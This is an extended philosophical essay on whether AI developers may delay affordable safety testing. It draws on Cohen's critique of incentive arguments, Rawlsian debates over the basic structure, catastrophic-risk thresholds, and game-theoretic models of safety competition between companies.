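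Hansson, drawing on the philosopher Robert Nozick, adds that a theory of rights can't supply the threshold, because a tradition that treats stealing a pin as a violation has no principled way to ignore a small probability of harm. Well-informed people choose very different thresholds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development because he hopes that AI would protect us from other dangers. Saunders thinks that 0.1% is probably too high for a single decision. Häggström warns against applying a figure like Aaronson's to each new model, since a few dozen releases at 2% each would make extinction more likely than not.

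Nobody elected Aaronson, Saunders or the head of any AI company to choose this number for everyone else. But a developer can have a duty before anyone has defined its exact limits. Galloping a horse through a crowded market was wrong before towns had speed limits. A speed limit makes a vague duty definite, and careful people also learn from it how fast they may go.

A 0.1% chance of extinction is well outside the vague area. The release would give everyone alive a one-in-1,000 chance of being killed. Hansson reports that the most common proposed limits for ignoring a lethal risk are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. He doesn't claim that these conventions are objectively correct, and a public might knowingly accept more danger for a large enough benefit, but a developer can't make that choice for them. On Hansson's view, people have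 a right not to be endangered even without a regulator, and a fair social system is what allows others to override that right. The lack of a public threshold would therefore give the developer less permission to take risks.

A developer can often tell what it must do without knowing the threshold. In the tugboat case, the court weighed the price of a radio against the value of the cargo and did not have to decide what chance of losing a barge was acceptable. Suppose three months of work would cut the risk of extinction from 0.05% to 0.04% and cost the developer $2 billion. That would prevent 800,000 expected deaths at $2,500 each, far less than rich countries routinely spend to prevent a road death. Even if the staff had overestimated the reduction a hundredfold, the cost would be $250,000 for each expected death prevented. Harm to patients from the delay is a reason not to wait, but a great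 many patients would have to suffer to change the answer.

The comparison becomes much harder if the developer finishes the three months and its staff then ask for three more years. Further work might achieve little, while the public would wait much longer for whatever good the model could do. The developer would still have a duty not to endanger people, but what that duty required would depend on how much progress the public was willing to give up for safety. Häggström thinks this calls for democratic consent, since giving every person a veto would stop any project that affected many people. Until there is a way to obtain that consent, Saunders would at minimum involve people with no conflict of interest. He would not leave the decision to the safety staff either, because people who have worked hard to make something safe struggle to think critically about how it could still go wrong.

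## May a developer withhold safety it could afford until the law demands it?

Suppose a developer's executives agree that a company must not cause a catastrophe, and that three more months of testing would be worth the cost. They still plan to release the model today, and say they will do the testing once a law requires it or somebody makes up for the lost sales. They accept the aim but hold back the means, and G. A. Cohen found much the same combination in a common defence of high pay.

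### The kidnapper and the tax cut

Rawls's difference principle permits social and economic inequalities when they benefit the worst off. Rawls thought high pay for talented people could qualify, because if they work harder for more money, the extra output may raise everyone's standard of living, including the poorest people's. Margaret Thatcher's supporters argued similarly for low taxes on high incomes, and in March 1988 her government cut Britain's top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%.

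Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, accepts the difference principle and grants that if the top tax rate went back to 60%, talented rich people would work less and the poor would be worse off. He then asks whether the rich would be unable to work as hard or unwilling to. An executive might need expensive holidays to keep going, but he could still afford them after a 60% tax. Cohen concludes that most of the rich could work as hard as before but would choose not to, so the poor need the inequality only because of that choice.

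He compares this with an argument about a kidnapping. Children should be with their parents, and this child will not come home unless the parents pay, so the parents should pay. A family friend could sensibly give this advice. The premises are just as true when the kidnapper states them, but he ought to be ashamed to make the argument, because he is the one making the second premise true. Cohen claims that an argument can be respectable when a bystander presents it and fail when it comes from the person whose choice it relies on. He doesn't claim that well-paid people are as bad as kidnappers.

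Cohen therefore tests the argument by imagining any member of a society presenting it face to face to any other member. Managers might tell unemployed people that taxes on managers should stay low for the sake of the unemployed, since managers would otherwise work less. The unemployed could ask why the managers would work less when they would still be far better off than the unemployed. The managers can't reply that the inequality is necessary, because they are making it necessary themselves. They could reply that they deserve their incomes or have a right to them, and Cohen's objection would then no longer apply. But Rawls doesn't use such claims to justify inequality, and many defenders of incentives are proud of not relying on them.

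Cohen therefore distinguishes two readings of the difference principle. On the lax reading, an inequality is just if the worst off need it given what talented people intend to do, while on the strict reading it is just only if they would need it whatever anyone intended. He imagines a doctor who could get £40,000 a year for a hospital post, although about £15,000 would cover everything she needs to do the job and make up for its special burdens. The lax reading lets her take the £40,000 if that is what hospitals must offer. Cohen thinks that if she sincerely accepts the principle as a guide to her own conduct, she will ask for £15,000 and leave £25,000 for people who need it more. *The Permissibility of Prerogative Grounded Incentives in Liberal Egalitarianism* (2005) summarises his position as the view that the principle is acceptable but needs an egalitarian ethos.

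### Unwilling or unable?

The developer's argument has the same structure. The world should avoid an AI catastrophe, and the developer will not spend three more months on testing unless it is paid, so it should be paid. A civil servant could give a minister this advice without embarrassment, but a chief executive who made the argument to a member of the public would have to explain why the company wouldn't do the testing anyway.

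Whether she has a good answer depends partly on money. Suppose the company would earn $100 million if it released the model now and $80 million if it waited three months, and the government offers $20 million to cover the difference. What the $20 million buys depends on how much the company needs to earn to stay in business.

| Income the company needs | Shortfall if it waits | What the $20 million pays for |
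|---|---|---|
| $50 million | None | Unwillingness |
| $90 million | $10 million | Half inability, half unwillingness |
| $100 million | $20 million | Inability |

A company that needs $50 million could wait and still have $30 million to spare. The whole subsidy would pay it to do something it could already do, like the £25,000 that the doctor doesn't need. A company that needs $90 million can't survive the wait without help. If it asks for $10 million, it can say face to face, without shame, that it is asking for help. If it holds out for the full $20 million, Cohen's objection applies to the other $10 million.

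A company may also claim that it won't adopt safety measures until the law requires them, when in fact it would adopt them anyway. Cohen sets such bluffs aside because he is criticizing an argument whose premises are true. A government can't set them aside so easily, since a bluff and an honest refusal look the same from outside.

Claims of inability also need scrutiny. Perhaps the company needed $50 million until it signed a data centre lease last year that raised the figure to $90 million. Or perhaps its lenders will withdraw unless it earns $90 million, in which case the company is unable to wait because the lenders are unwilling to let it. Cohen says that the further back we trace the causes of an inequality, the more options we find that somebody chose to close. He also refuses to count an inability that comes only from being used to high rewards, since people can change their habits.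 A company whose investors are used to doubling their money is in a similar position. It may really be unable to wait this year, but that doesn't show that the public should pay next year as well.

A company that is truly unable to wait can't fairly be accused of bargaining in bad faith, but it still has a duty not to endanger people. A restaurant that can't afford a working refrigerator can reasonably ask its landlord to reduce the rent, but it still shouldn't serve spoiled meat.

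### Waiting for a law

The executives may say that they don't want money, and that they would welcome a law and obey it willingly, but will keep to their present release schedule until it passes. This sounds better than asking for money, because a law wouldn't reward the company for having held out. But if the company could afford the testing, the public needs the law partly because the company won't do the testing without it, and the stranger on the train can ask the executives about that too.

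Cohen says in a footnote that laws against crime are usually justified, but that our need for them shows that all is not well with society. Likewise, a safety law may be an excellent idea even though some of the companies that call for it are the reason it is necessary. Even if those companies are sincere and right about the law, we can still ask why they don't already do what it would require.

A developer might honestly answer that a law would bind its rivals too, while waiting alone would achieve little. This claim about competition explains the developer's refusal only if it is true, and it is different from saying that nobody has required it to act.

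Executives can avoid the question by describing their own decisions as if they were outside their control. Cohen noticed that British academics who wanted higher pay tended to say that academics would go abroad, rather than "we'll go abroad". An AI executive does the same when she tells a committee that "the industry won't slow down voluntarily". Her forecast may be accurate, but she decides what one part of the industry does.

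She might also say that anyone in her position would do the same. Cohen replies that a slave need not be impressed when his master tells him that the slave would also have kept slaves if he had been born into the right family. What people in a certain position usually do doesn't settle whether they can justify it.

She could also stop claiming to share the aim. If a kidnapper stops saying that children belong with their parents and says only that parents ought to pay ransoms, he is no longer inconsistent, but he still has to justify the kidnapping. A company that said it owed its owners as much profit as the law allowed, and owed the public nothing beyond what the law required, would not be hypocritical either, but it would still have to explain to everyone else why they should bear the risk.

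### Is a developer more like the doctor or the kidnapper?

The objection is stronger against a developer than against a well-paid doctor in two respects. The first is responsibility. No single rich person makes it true that the rich would work less at a 60% tax rate, because that takes many people making similar choices. Cohen answers that a member of a large gang of kidnappers can't excuse himself by saying that the others would hold the child without him, but he admits that a person may be less responsible for a result he causes together with others. A developer can't use even that partial excuse, because it decides alone whether to test its own model.

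The other is that a doctor who turns down a hospital job only withholds help, while a developer that skips the testing endangers people. A closer comparison would be a surgeon who took the job and then said she would sterilise her instruments only for an extra £25,000. No hospital would regard that as a normal salary negotiation, even if she needed the money.

The developer also differs from a kidnapper, who takes the child in order to get paid. The developer wants to sell a useful product and would release it today even without a subsidy. Some philosophers would therefore say that it is giving a warning, not making a threat. Cohen accepts the distinction but finds it little reassurance, because a kidnapper who liked children and would happily keep this one if the parents didn't pay would also, by that definition, be giving only a warning.

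Cohen's argument was about pay for skill and talent, and he expressly set aside the case for high returns on invested capital. Much of the $20 million would go to the company's investors, who may have claims that a talented employee doesn't. So the parallel is incomplete, and we have to check separately whether the main replies to Cohen work for a company.

### Does a company have a life of its own?

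Cohen accepts what Scheffler calls an agent-centred prerogative, which lets people pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent instead of devoting themselves entirely to the worst off. A doctor can therefore give some weight to living near her friends, having her evenings free and taking a holiday. If the £15,000 post would make her miserable, Cohen would let her ask for more on the separate ground that people with unusually hard jobs need extra pay just to be as well off as everyone else. He thinks a modest prerogative justifies some inequality, but not the gap between rich and poor in Britain.

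It is much less clear what this prerogative could justify for a company. People have the prerogative because each of us has one life, and a morality that took every hour of it for other people's benefit would leave us nothing of our own. A company has no life of its own that gets worse if it earns $80 million this year instead of $100 million.

But the lives of people connected with the company may go worse, and their interests are the best substitute for the personal prerogative. If 100,000 shareholders split the $20 million loss equally, each loses $200. Some of them may be retired people who would notice, but very few would have to give up anything central to their lives. It would be different if the loss fell on a founder who had mortgaged her house, or if the company had to dismiss fifty people in a town with no other employer. The company could then truthfully name particular people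 who would lose a great deal if it waited.

The total loss of $20 million still matters when we decide whether the testing is worth doing, even if each shareholder loses little. Cohen makes a similar point about gains. Defenders of high salaries say that a doctor's £25,000 would make little difference to any one poor person, and he replies that, by that reasoning, it would be pointless to collect income tax from any one taxpayer. The prerogative, however, protects each person's ability to lead her own life, and a loss of $200 hardly threatens that.

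Investors also have a claim that the doctor's friends and family lack, because executives have promised to look after their money. A promise can be a good reason to turn down an expensive project that would merely be nice, but it is a poor reason to endanger strangers, who had no part in making it. Someone who has promised his brother a lift to the airport may refuse to help a colleague move house that afternoon, but the promise doesn't entitle him to drive at twice the speed limit.

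The personal prerogative therefore helps a developer less than it helps a doctor. It also permits only doing less good than one could, and releasing an undertested model goes beyond that.

### Other reasons to want the money

Estlund (1998), in *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls*, argues that Cohen concedes more than he realised by allowing people to put their own interests ahead of the worst off to some extent. If I may do this for myself, then surely I may do it for people I love. I may also do it for moral reasons, including ones that don't outweigh the claims of the worst off. And sometimes another duty does outweigh those claims, so I have to put it first.

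In his main example, Paul earns about $30,000 running a small restaurant, which he enjoys. His brother Peter runs the house they share and finds it tolerable but burdensome. Paul would love to be a doctor in a poor area, and would do it for about $30,000 if he had only himself to consider. But Peter wants to be a musician, and he can do that and still manage the household only if Paul earns $100,000. Paul thinks it would be unfair to follow his own dream while Peter gives up his, so he won't become a doctor for less than $100,000. He isn't greedy, and telling him to leave Peter with the housework for the sake of equality would be an odd way to show fraternity.

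Estlund adds the examples of a woman who wants to send her children to college and a man who wants to keep his ageing mother in her own home. If motives like these are acceptable, people who care about the worst off may still insist on high pay, and a just society could contain a good deal of inequality. He grants for the sake of argument that justice applies to people's choices in the market, and not only to the basic structure, but says it is one consideration among several in those choices.

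A developer can use this reply more easily than the plain prerogative, because a company can have moral purposes even though it has no private life. The developer might say that the $20 million would pay for research on a neglected disease, or for safety research on its next model. Paul's argument works because he wants the extra money for Peter and would be satisfied with an arrangement that gave Peter what he needs. A developer that cites medical research should likewise be willing to put the $20 million into a fund reserved for that research, and if it isn't, it wants the money for something else.

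Another of Estlund's examples raises a problem for even a sincere developer. He imagines that he has carelessly driven over a rich neighbour's prize garden. He could do more for people who need help by spending his spare hours producing free educational software, but he owes it to the neighbour to repair the garden if the neighbour wants that. Estlund uses the case to show that helping the worst off doesn't always come first. It also shows that a person who has damaged something can't always choose a more useful project over repairing it. If that is true of a garden, a developer can hardly leave a known danger in its own model because it would like to pay for a vaccine instead.

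Estlund says he is discussing exceptions to the demands of social justice, and he leaves open whether morality in general has similar exceptions. Paul may decline to become a doctor, but nothing in the argument suggests that if he becomes one, he may take risks with his patients until his brother's music lessons are paid for.

### Can anyone check what a developer can afford?

Andrew Williams's objection to Cohen is about whether principles of justice can work as public rules, not about how much people may keep for themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), Williams thinks we have weighty reasons to prefer principles that can. Everyone should be able to know the rules without that knowledge causing the rules to fail. People should be able to work out what the rules require of them from information they can get, and others should be able to see whether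 people are complying, at least on the whole. A rule against littering passes because anyone can see how much litter is on the street, even though nobody knows who dropped what.

Cohen's egalitarian ethos seems to fail. To judge whether the doctor is doing her part, we would have to know which of the jobs open to her would most benefit the worst off, how burdensome she would find it, and how far her prerogative extends, and she may not know these things herself. Williams gives three reasons why this matters. People can't freely accept limits on their conduct if they can't tell what the limits are. They also can't see one another as partners in a fair scheme if nobody knows who is keeping to it. And a society is more likely to keep supporting principles of justice when its members can see people following them.

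Cohen replies that we often have to rely on good faith. Suppose a husband says his back hurts too much to do the washing up. His wife can't measure his pain or weigh it exactly against the chores each of them has done. Most people would still say that husbands should do a fair share of the housework, and that this one should be honest about his back. The philosopher Casal says that justice here requires "good-faith efforts, not omniscience". *Gender, Social Justice and Publicity* (2021) adds that supporters of an egalitarian ethos could reformulate it in several plausible ways that might satisfy Williams.

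Williams's argument helps a developer less than it helps a doctor when the question is what the developer can afford. Only the doctor knows how much she would dislike the job, and a society that sent inspectors to find out would be unpleasant to live in. An auditor can read a company's accounts, loan agreements and budgets without intruding on anyone's private life. The accounts may be misleading, for instance if the company has moved profits to an affiliate so that it seems to need $90 million. But a company that says it can't afford safety and won't open its books gives the public a reason to doubt it.

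An outsider can confirm that a three-month testing period has passed, but it is harder to check whether the staff spent it looking for the faults that mattered. A more specific rule would help. Developers could agree to publish a test plan before they finish training a model, and to hold the model back until an outside evaluator confirms that they have carried out the plan. They could adopt this rule now, without legislation, and anyone could see who was following it.

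If Williams is right, developers and legislators have a good reason to replace vague promises of safety with rules that people can check. But he hasn't given developers a reason to do nothing until those rules exist, just as the lack of a rota wouldn't excuse the husband with the sore back from all housework.

### Should the public pay anyway?

Parents who pay a ransom aren't endorsing kidnapping, and Cohen thinks that paying talented people incentives likewise doesn't endorse their demand for them. If they will work less without high pay, refusing it may be reckless. He calls the lax difference principle a way of limiting damage, and says that in some conditions the injustice that comes with incentives is "the best injustice we can get".

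A government might reason similarly about the $20 million. Suppose three months of testing would reduce by one in 10,000 the chance of a disaster that kills a million people. That would prevent 100 expected deaths at $200,000 each. If there were no other way to get the testing done, refusing would be hard to defend. Cohen points out that poor people may rationally reject an offer that would make them better off, because they don't want to cooperate with something unfair. Strikers do this when they stay out longer than their wages can justify. But a minister who turned the developer down for that reason would be risking other people's lives.

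Paying a developer $20 million for three months of testing may encourage it to leave more undone next time, just as paying one kidnapper may encourage others. A government can also require the testing by law, while parents usually have no way to compel a kidnapper. If the company needs only $50 million, it can comply without a subsidy. If it needs $90 million, a $10 million loan might be enough.

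None of this makes the company's position on the train easier to defend. The minister treats its refusal as fixed because she can't change it in time, but the executives can reverse it this afternoon.

### How much can the objection require?

If Cohen is right, a developer that says it wants to avoid catastrophe shouldn't bargain over precautions that it can afford and agrees are worth taking. The last condition matters a great deal, because being able to afford a delay doesn't mean that a developer owes the public one. In the first row of the table, the company has $80 million left after one delay. It could wait another three months, lose a further $20 million, and still have more than the $50 million it needs, but it wouldn't owe the public a second delay for that reason alone.

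Suppose the company found nearly everything there was to find in the first three months, and three more would lower the chance of the same disaster by only one in 100 million. The extra months would then cost $2 billion for each expected death they prevented. If the stranger on the train asks why the company won't spend the extra time, the chief executive can now say that it would achieve almost nothing and that the money could save far more people in a hospital. That is a real answer, whether or not she intends to give any of the money to a hospital.

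If the chance were one in a million, the second delay would cost $20 million for each expected death averted, and the stranger and the chief executive could reasonably disagree about whether it was worth it.

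## Do principles of justice apply to AI developers directly?

In his complaint about incentives, Cohen assumes that Rawls's principles apply to people's choices, and not only to the rules under which they choose. Rawls's defenders reply that the difference principle applies only to institutions such as the tax code, property law and the organisation of markets. On their view, if those institutions make the worst off as well off as possible, the doctor who takes the £40,000 post does nothing unjust, because the principle doesn't apply to her choice. An AI developer could make the same argument about its release schedule, claiming that legislators have to follow principles of justice while it only has to follow the law.

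Even if this defence works, the developer still has a duty not to endanger people. But the defence would free it from other demands, such as making its models benefit the worst off or giving the public a say in how it builds them.

### Cohen's dilemma

Cohen answered the defence in "Where the Action Is" (1997). He later reprinted it almost unchanged in *Rescuing Justice and Equality*, according to Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (3)* (2009). He asks what the basic structure includes, and argues that Rawls's view is in trouble however Rawls answers.

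Suppose the basic structure includes only coercive law. Rawls started with it because it deeply affects people's prospects, but law isn't the only thing that does. Cohen's main example is the family. The law may treat husbands and wives identically, while custom still leaves wives who have jobs with most of the housework. If institutions matter to justice because of their deep effects, it seems arbitrary to count the law and ignore the custom.

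Now suppose the basic structure includes whatever profoundly shapes people's lives. It then includes the custom of dividing housework unequally. But a custom consists of what people do, so if this one is unjust, principles of justice must apply to how at least some husbands behave. Rawls's principles would therefore apply to a great deal of private conduct, which his defenders wanted to avoid.

Rawls seems to have been unsure where the family belongs. He lists it among the major institutions. But when the philosopher Susan Moller Okin complained that he had not applied his principles to it, he compared it to associations such as businesses, according to Rentala's *Analyzing the Influence of Big Tech Through the Rawlsian Basic Structure*, an undergraduate thesis that Berkey supervised.

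Both halves of the dilemma apply to AI. Imagine that every large employer in a city screens job applicants with the same model, which marks people down for gaps in their employment. A woman who has spent five years looking after her children applies for 200 jobs and gets no interviews. A statute barring her from those jobs would clearly raise a question of justice, and she is no better off when the employers exclude her without a statute.

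The wider reading easily covers AI models. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that certain advanced AI systems have become "de facto centers of power" that shape information and coordinate behaviour, rather than just tools of existing institutions. The wider reading also covers the decisions behind the models. Suppose five developers customarily test each new model for two weeks. The custom consists only of what those companies do, so anyone who calls it unjust is criticising the companies. A developer that tests for longer changes a fifth of the industry's practice, whereas a couple who share the housework equally barely affect the custom in their country.

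A critic of Cohen writing in New Left Review argues that singling out coercive institutions is not arbitrary, because people can't leave their society's basic political and economic arrangements the way they can leave a church or a club. The critic adds that Cohen admits people are free to defy the morality they grew up with, and that Rawls can therefore still distinguish the structure from the choices people make within it.

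That is a good reason to take special care over the law. But the woman with 200 rejections can't easily escape either, and someone who has never used a chatbot can't leave a world in which a developer has released a dangerous model. A Rawlsian could reply that we can't escape earthquakes, and that being in danger is different from being under someone's orders. This is true, but unlike an earthquake, the danger from the model results from a developer's decision to release it. The point about freedom helps the developer even less, because the more freely it could have done the testing, the more reasonable it is to ask why it didn't.

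### Gabriel's argument

Iason Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, takes a fairly wide view of the basic structure but tries to say where it ends. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that major institutions now consist of people and technology working together, and that each changes how the other behaves. An engineer who studies a bridge doesn't change it, but a lender can change the customer it assesses. In an example Gabriel borrows from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, a lender that labels a customer a risk charges her more for a loan, which makes her more likely to default.

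Gabriel finds two grounds in Rawls for applying principles of distributive justice to a practice, and thinks some uses of AI now meet both. The first is that society needs the practice to preserve background justice, which markets erode if nobody corrects them. AI systems now help decide who gets welfare, credit and insurance, so they can strengthen or undo that correction. The second is that the practice has a "profound and pervasive impact" on people's life chances. A system easily has such an impact if it helps decide whether someone loses her food benefits or how often the police stop her.

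AI in these roles must therefore respect basic liberties, which Gabriel thinks may now include protection against invasive surveillance and manipulation. It must also promote fair opportunity, which may require more than applying the same formula to all applicants if some start with unfair disadvantages.

The difference principle is more demanding. Suppose the poorest claimants of a welfare agency now receive $900 a month, and the agency can choose between three AI systems. They would receive $880 under the cheapest, $950 under another, and $1,000 under the best. The cheapest fails because it makes the poorest worse off, however efficient it is. The $950 system also falls short of the full standard, because the best system would give them more. Gabriel also denies that companies may design whatever they like so long as the government redistributes money afterwards, which directly challenges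 Pogge's suggestion that people can leave distributive justice entirely to the tax code. Some inequalities are easier to prevent at the design stage, and a later payment may not restore the self-respect of someone whom a system has treated as inferior.

Publicity is the requirement that matters most for the three-month case. Citizens should be able to know and accept the reasons for how major institutions treat them. Gabriel concludes that "purely private goals" can't justify using AI in certain public settings, and that those who develop or deploy it there have a duty to test it first and explain its performance in non-technical language.

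Gabriel wants the testing so that the public can debate the system. That purpose differs from the purpose of the duty the developer is trying to avoid, though the two duties may look the same. A developer could give the public something to debate by testing its model thoroughly and publishing a clear account of a dangerous fault, and still endanger them by releasing the model with the fault in it. Principles for distributing liberties, opportunities and income also don't specify how large a chance of losing all of them is acceptable. Publicity does limit the reasons a developer may give. Avoiding lost sales is a private goal, so in these settings it can't justify an early release by itself.

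### Where does the basic structure end?

Gabriel is more cautious about AI outside the main political and economic institutions. He thinks search engines and recommendation systems probably have profound effects too, since they influence what people believe and want. But he is less sure that they help preserve background justice, and he calls the attempt to extend the principles to them "somewhat inconclusive". According to *AI and Structural Injustice*, how far AI is part of the structure of society is an open research question.

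The boundary is especially hard to draw for general-purpose models. A benefits agency may use a model to assess claims while another customer uses the same model to write birthday poems. Gabriel's principles clearly cover the first use and probably not the second, but the developer trained the model before either customer signed up. It would be easier to apply the principles to the agency, which knows what it is using the model for. The developer would then have to make a model that the agency can test, explain and correct.

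Gabriel thinks developers have some duties even where the principles of justice don't apply to them directly. Rawls thought that justice also restricts activities outside the basic structure. For example, he didn't count the media as part of that structure, but thought a just society must arrange the media so that citizens keep fair political influence. Gabriel suggests that groups that create new technologies likewise have "duties of deployment", meaning duties to support just institutions and not subvert them.

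Gabriel also cites the social scientist Langdon Winner, who argues that citizens have a right to be consulted about any technology with a great enough impact. Critics may object that this would leave little room for private experiments. Gabriel replies that people are freer when someone regulates the practices that could interfere with their freedom. Winner's argument suits catastrophic risk better than the rest of the discussion does, because it depends on how much a technology could do to people, not on which institution uses it.

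*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) argues that companies should apply Rawls's principles to themselves, because companies help to structure society and governments can't make it just on their own. Both claims are true, but it doesn't follow that the same principles work on a smaller scale. If an AI company whose worst-paid employee earns $90,000 applied the difference principle to its own staff, it would raise that employee's salary first, which would do nothing for the country's poorest people and might make the company's products more expensive for them. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) makes the opposite complaint, that researchers who borrow principles for the basic structure still lack principles designed to govern individual actions.

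### Does it matter which side of the line a company is on?

Business ethicists were debating whether companies belong to the basic structure of society before the question arose about AI. Westerstrand (2025), in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, describes the two main camps. Abe Singer would keep companies out of the basic structure to protect freedom of association, and have public institutions regulate them. Blanc and Al-Amoudi (2013), in *Corporate Institutions in a Weakened Welfare State*, would include more companies because the welfare state has declined in Western countries over several decades. Rentala explains their view as being that companies belong to the basic structure only when the welfare state is weak.

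If the same is true of safety law, a developer would enter the basic structure when regulation was weak and leave it once regulation became adequate. That has some appeal, because the developer would owe more when the public had less protection. But a developer could then put itself in the basic structure by lobbying successfully against a safety law. That result is fair if membership brings only duties, but alarming if it also brings authority, because the developer would gain authority by blocking regulation.

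Berkey (2021), in *Rawlsian Institutionalism and Business Ethics*, rejects the assumption, which both camps tend to share, that principles of justice bind companies only if they are part of the basic structure. He thinks we should care how companies affect people's economic and social conditions, and that this concern also applies to companies outside the basic structure.

Rentala quotes an example from an earlier draft of the article, in which the leaders of dozens of major American corporations become convinced that poverty in the country is deeply unjust. They voluntarily hire many more poor people and pay them better, and vast numbers escape poverty. Berkey says that Rawlsians can't count this as an improvement in justice, because the basic structure hasn't changed. According to Rentala, Berkey gives three reasons for asking companies to promote the values behind justice directly. Companies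 can affect those values more than individuals can, they have no personal projects or relationships to protect, and the state can't achieve some of those values alone.

A Rawlsian could answer that the newly hired workers have no security, since the next executives could cancel the policy. That is a reason to prefer a law, but it hardly shows that the policy did nothing for justice. Westerstrand objects instead that Berkey risks bending Rawls's theory beyond what Rawls would accept. She may well be right about Rawls, but Berkey is arguing that Rawls was mistaken to restrict principles of justice to the basic structure, so Rawls's disagreement isn't much of an objection.

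If Berkey is right, a developer can't wait for Rawls scholars to classify it before considering the people its models affect. The classification may still matter to the separate question of who should be in charge of the decisions.

### Looking at more than one company

The philosopher Alex John London approaches that question through the ethics of medical research. In the United States, much of this field follows the Belmont Report of 1979, whose principles underlie the rules for the boards that review federally funded studies on people. Many writers want similar reviews for AI. In *A Justice-Led Approach to AI Innovation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, London argues that such reviews would miss a great deal because the boards examine one study at a time. A dozen trials may each carry a reasonable risk but together expose patients to risks that researchers could have avoided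 by coordinating.

The same problem arises when five developers each release four models a year. Each company's review board could carefully examine and approve all of its own releases without anyone deciding whether the combined risk was acceptable. London also observes that existing frameworks rarely spell out the duties of the executives, politicians and funders who make many of the most important decisions about innovation. For example, a board that examines a model's test results may have no say over a chief executive's decision to allow two weeks for testing.

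London therefore wants AI ethics to concentrate on basic social institutions, and he counts more institutions as basic than many Rawlsians would. He includes private organisations that provide health care, education, legal services, scientific research and services in the market. But he doesn't conclude that each organisation must correct every injustice it sees. When a new technology destroys jobs, for example, he says that helping the workers is the responsibility of government and civil society, not of the innovator alone.

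London would give companies incentives to bring their interests closer to the aims of justice. Cohen would ask why executives who already share those aims need incentives, but London is designing institutions for executives who may not share them. He thinks a private company can be one of society's basic institutions and still need others to oversee it.

### Answering to the public or acting for it

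Lechterman explains why many people feel pulled both ways on whether principles of justice apply to AI developers directly. On the traditional view, a technology can't belong to society's basic structure, and principles of justice apply to it only through the institutions that use or regulate it. Developers then need not promote justice, and may be usurping a public role if they try. Critics of this view ask how anyone can respond to the injustices AI causes if AI stays outside the basic structure. Some writers want AI models themselves to promote equality, or want developers to give the public a part in training them. Lechterman thinks the division of moral labour, which philosophers worked out before AI was widespread, now needs "a major upgrade" at the very least.

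Both worries are reasonable, and they conflict mainly if joining the basic structure would entitle a developer to pursue justice as it sees fit. Most people who work in major institutions have less freedom to do that than private individuals have. A tax inspector may believe, perhaps rightly, that the rich pay far too little, but she can't raise their tax bills. A private donor with the same opinion can give his money to whichever poor people he likes. The inspector has less freedom because she exercises public power, and the public is entitled to control how she uses it.

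The same goes for a developer whose model handles benefit claims for half a country. If Gabriel is right, the developer must be ready to explain how the model ranks claims, and officials should be able to inspect it and overrule it. If the executives conclude that the payments set by statute are unjustly low, they can say so in public, but they can't have the model quietly approve claims that the statute excludes. Even though the worst off would gain, this would bypass the democratic procedures on which Ferretti bases his legitimacy argument. Gabriel's difference principle is therefore safer as a standard for the legislature and the agency than as an instruction the developer may carry out on its own.

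Westerstrand thinks regulation alone can't cope with the power of technology companies, and would give the companies some of the responsibilities of the basic structure. This is sensible if it means they must test and explain their systems and let other people correct them, but much less so if it means they should decide who deserves what. Rentala argues that the largest technology companies are in some respects more coercive than the state, but still concludes that the state should regulate them and not treat them as part of the basic structure.

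A developer can spend three months repairing its own model without a public mandate, but it would need one to make the model give worse answers to the campaign staff of a party that planned to repeal a safety law. Even if the developer sincerely believed that this would save lives, and was right about the law, it would be interfering in an election. Because principles of justice apply to the developer, there would be a reason to stop the interference.

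## Does competition excuse a developer from exceeding the rules?

An AI company that won't spend three more months on testing can always argue that a less careful rival would use that time to release a model, take its customers and set the pace for everyone else. By this argument, restraint would lose a careful developer a lot of business without protecting anyone.

The defence treats three separate claims as one: that the developer can't afford to wait, that waiting would be unfair to it, and that waiting wouldn't lower the total risk. A developer can be right about one and wrong about the others. For example, a company with $40 billion in the bank can afford a delay, even if a more dangerous company would take its place. If a company is close to bankruptcy, a delay might make everybody safer but still be more than it can afford.

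### What the developer would lose

Suppose two ferries cross the same river. One captain overloads her boat, which lets her charge half the usual fare, and the other captain, who carries only a safe number, is losing passengers to her. Even if he can't stay in business, and isn't just unwilling to earn less, that wouldn't entitle him to overload his own boat.

The captain can fairly complain that his honesty loses him money, but his complaint is against the other captain and the inspector who ignores her. His own passengers haven't treated him unfairly, so he isn't entitled to recover his losses by endangering them. A developer that loses sales to a careless rival has a similar complaint against the rival and the legislature. Murphy's fair-share condition doesn't help the developer, because it limits how much people must do for others, and declining to overload a boat isn't a favour to its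 passengers.

If a developer follows the rules, the customers it turns away may all go to a competitor that exceeds them and causes a catastrophe. If that is likely, the developer's restraint could cause more harm than it prevents. This argument is about public safety, so a careful developer should take it more seriously than arguments about its own losses.

### When would each company wait for the other?

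In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that companies competing to be first could invest less in safety than they themselves would prefer. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and hardly any law dealt specifically with AI. In their simplest model, two companies each choose whether to take care or go fast. The invented numbers below show how much one company values each outcome in two games.

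| Outcome for the company | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 3 | 4 |
| It takes care, its rival goes fast | 0 | 0 |
| It goes fast, its rival takes care | 4 | 3 |
| Both go fast | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by going fast whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival takes care, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival goes fast. The rival has the same payoffs, so both go fast and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both took care. Promises to take care don't help by themselves, because each company would gain by breaking its promise.

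The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Here the company does best by taking care if its rival will, since 4 is more than 3, and goes fast only if it fears that the rival won't take care. If it thinks the chance that the rival takes care is *t*, taking care is worth 4*t* on average and going fast is worth 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*), so the company should take care if *t* is above two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the company does better by going fast whatever the value of *t*.

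A company that says "we would wait if our rivals did" is therefore describing a stag hunt. If it means what it says, it should try to find out what its rivals intend and let them see what it is doing.

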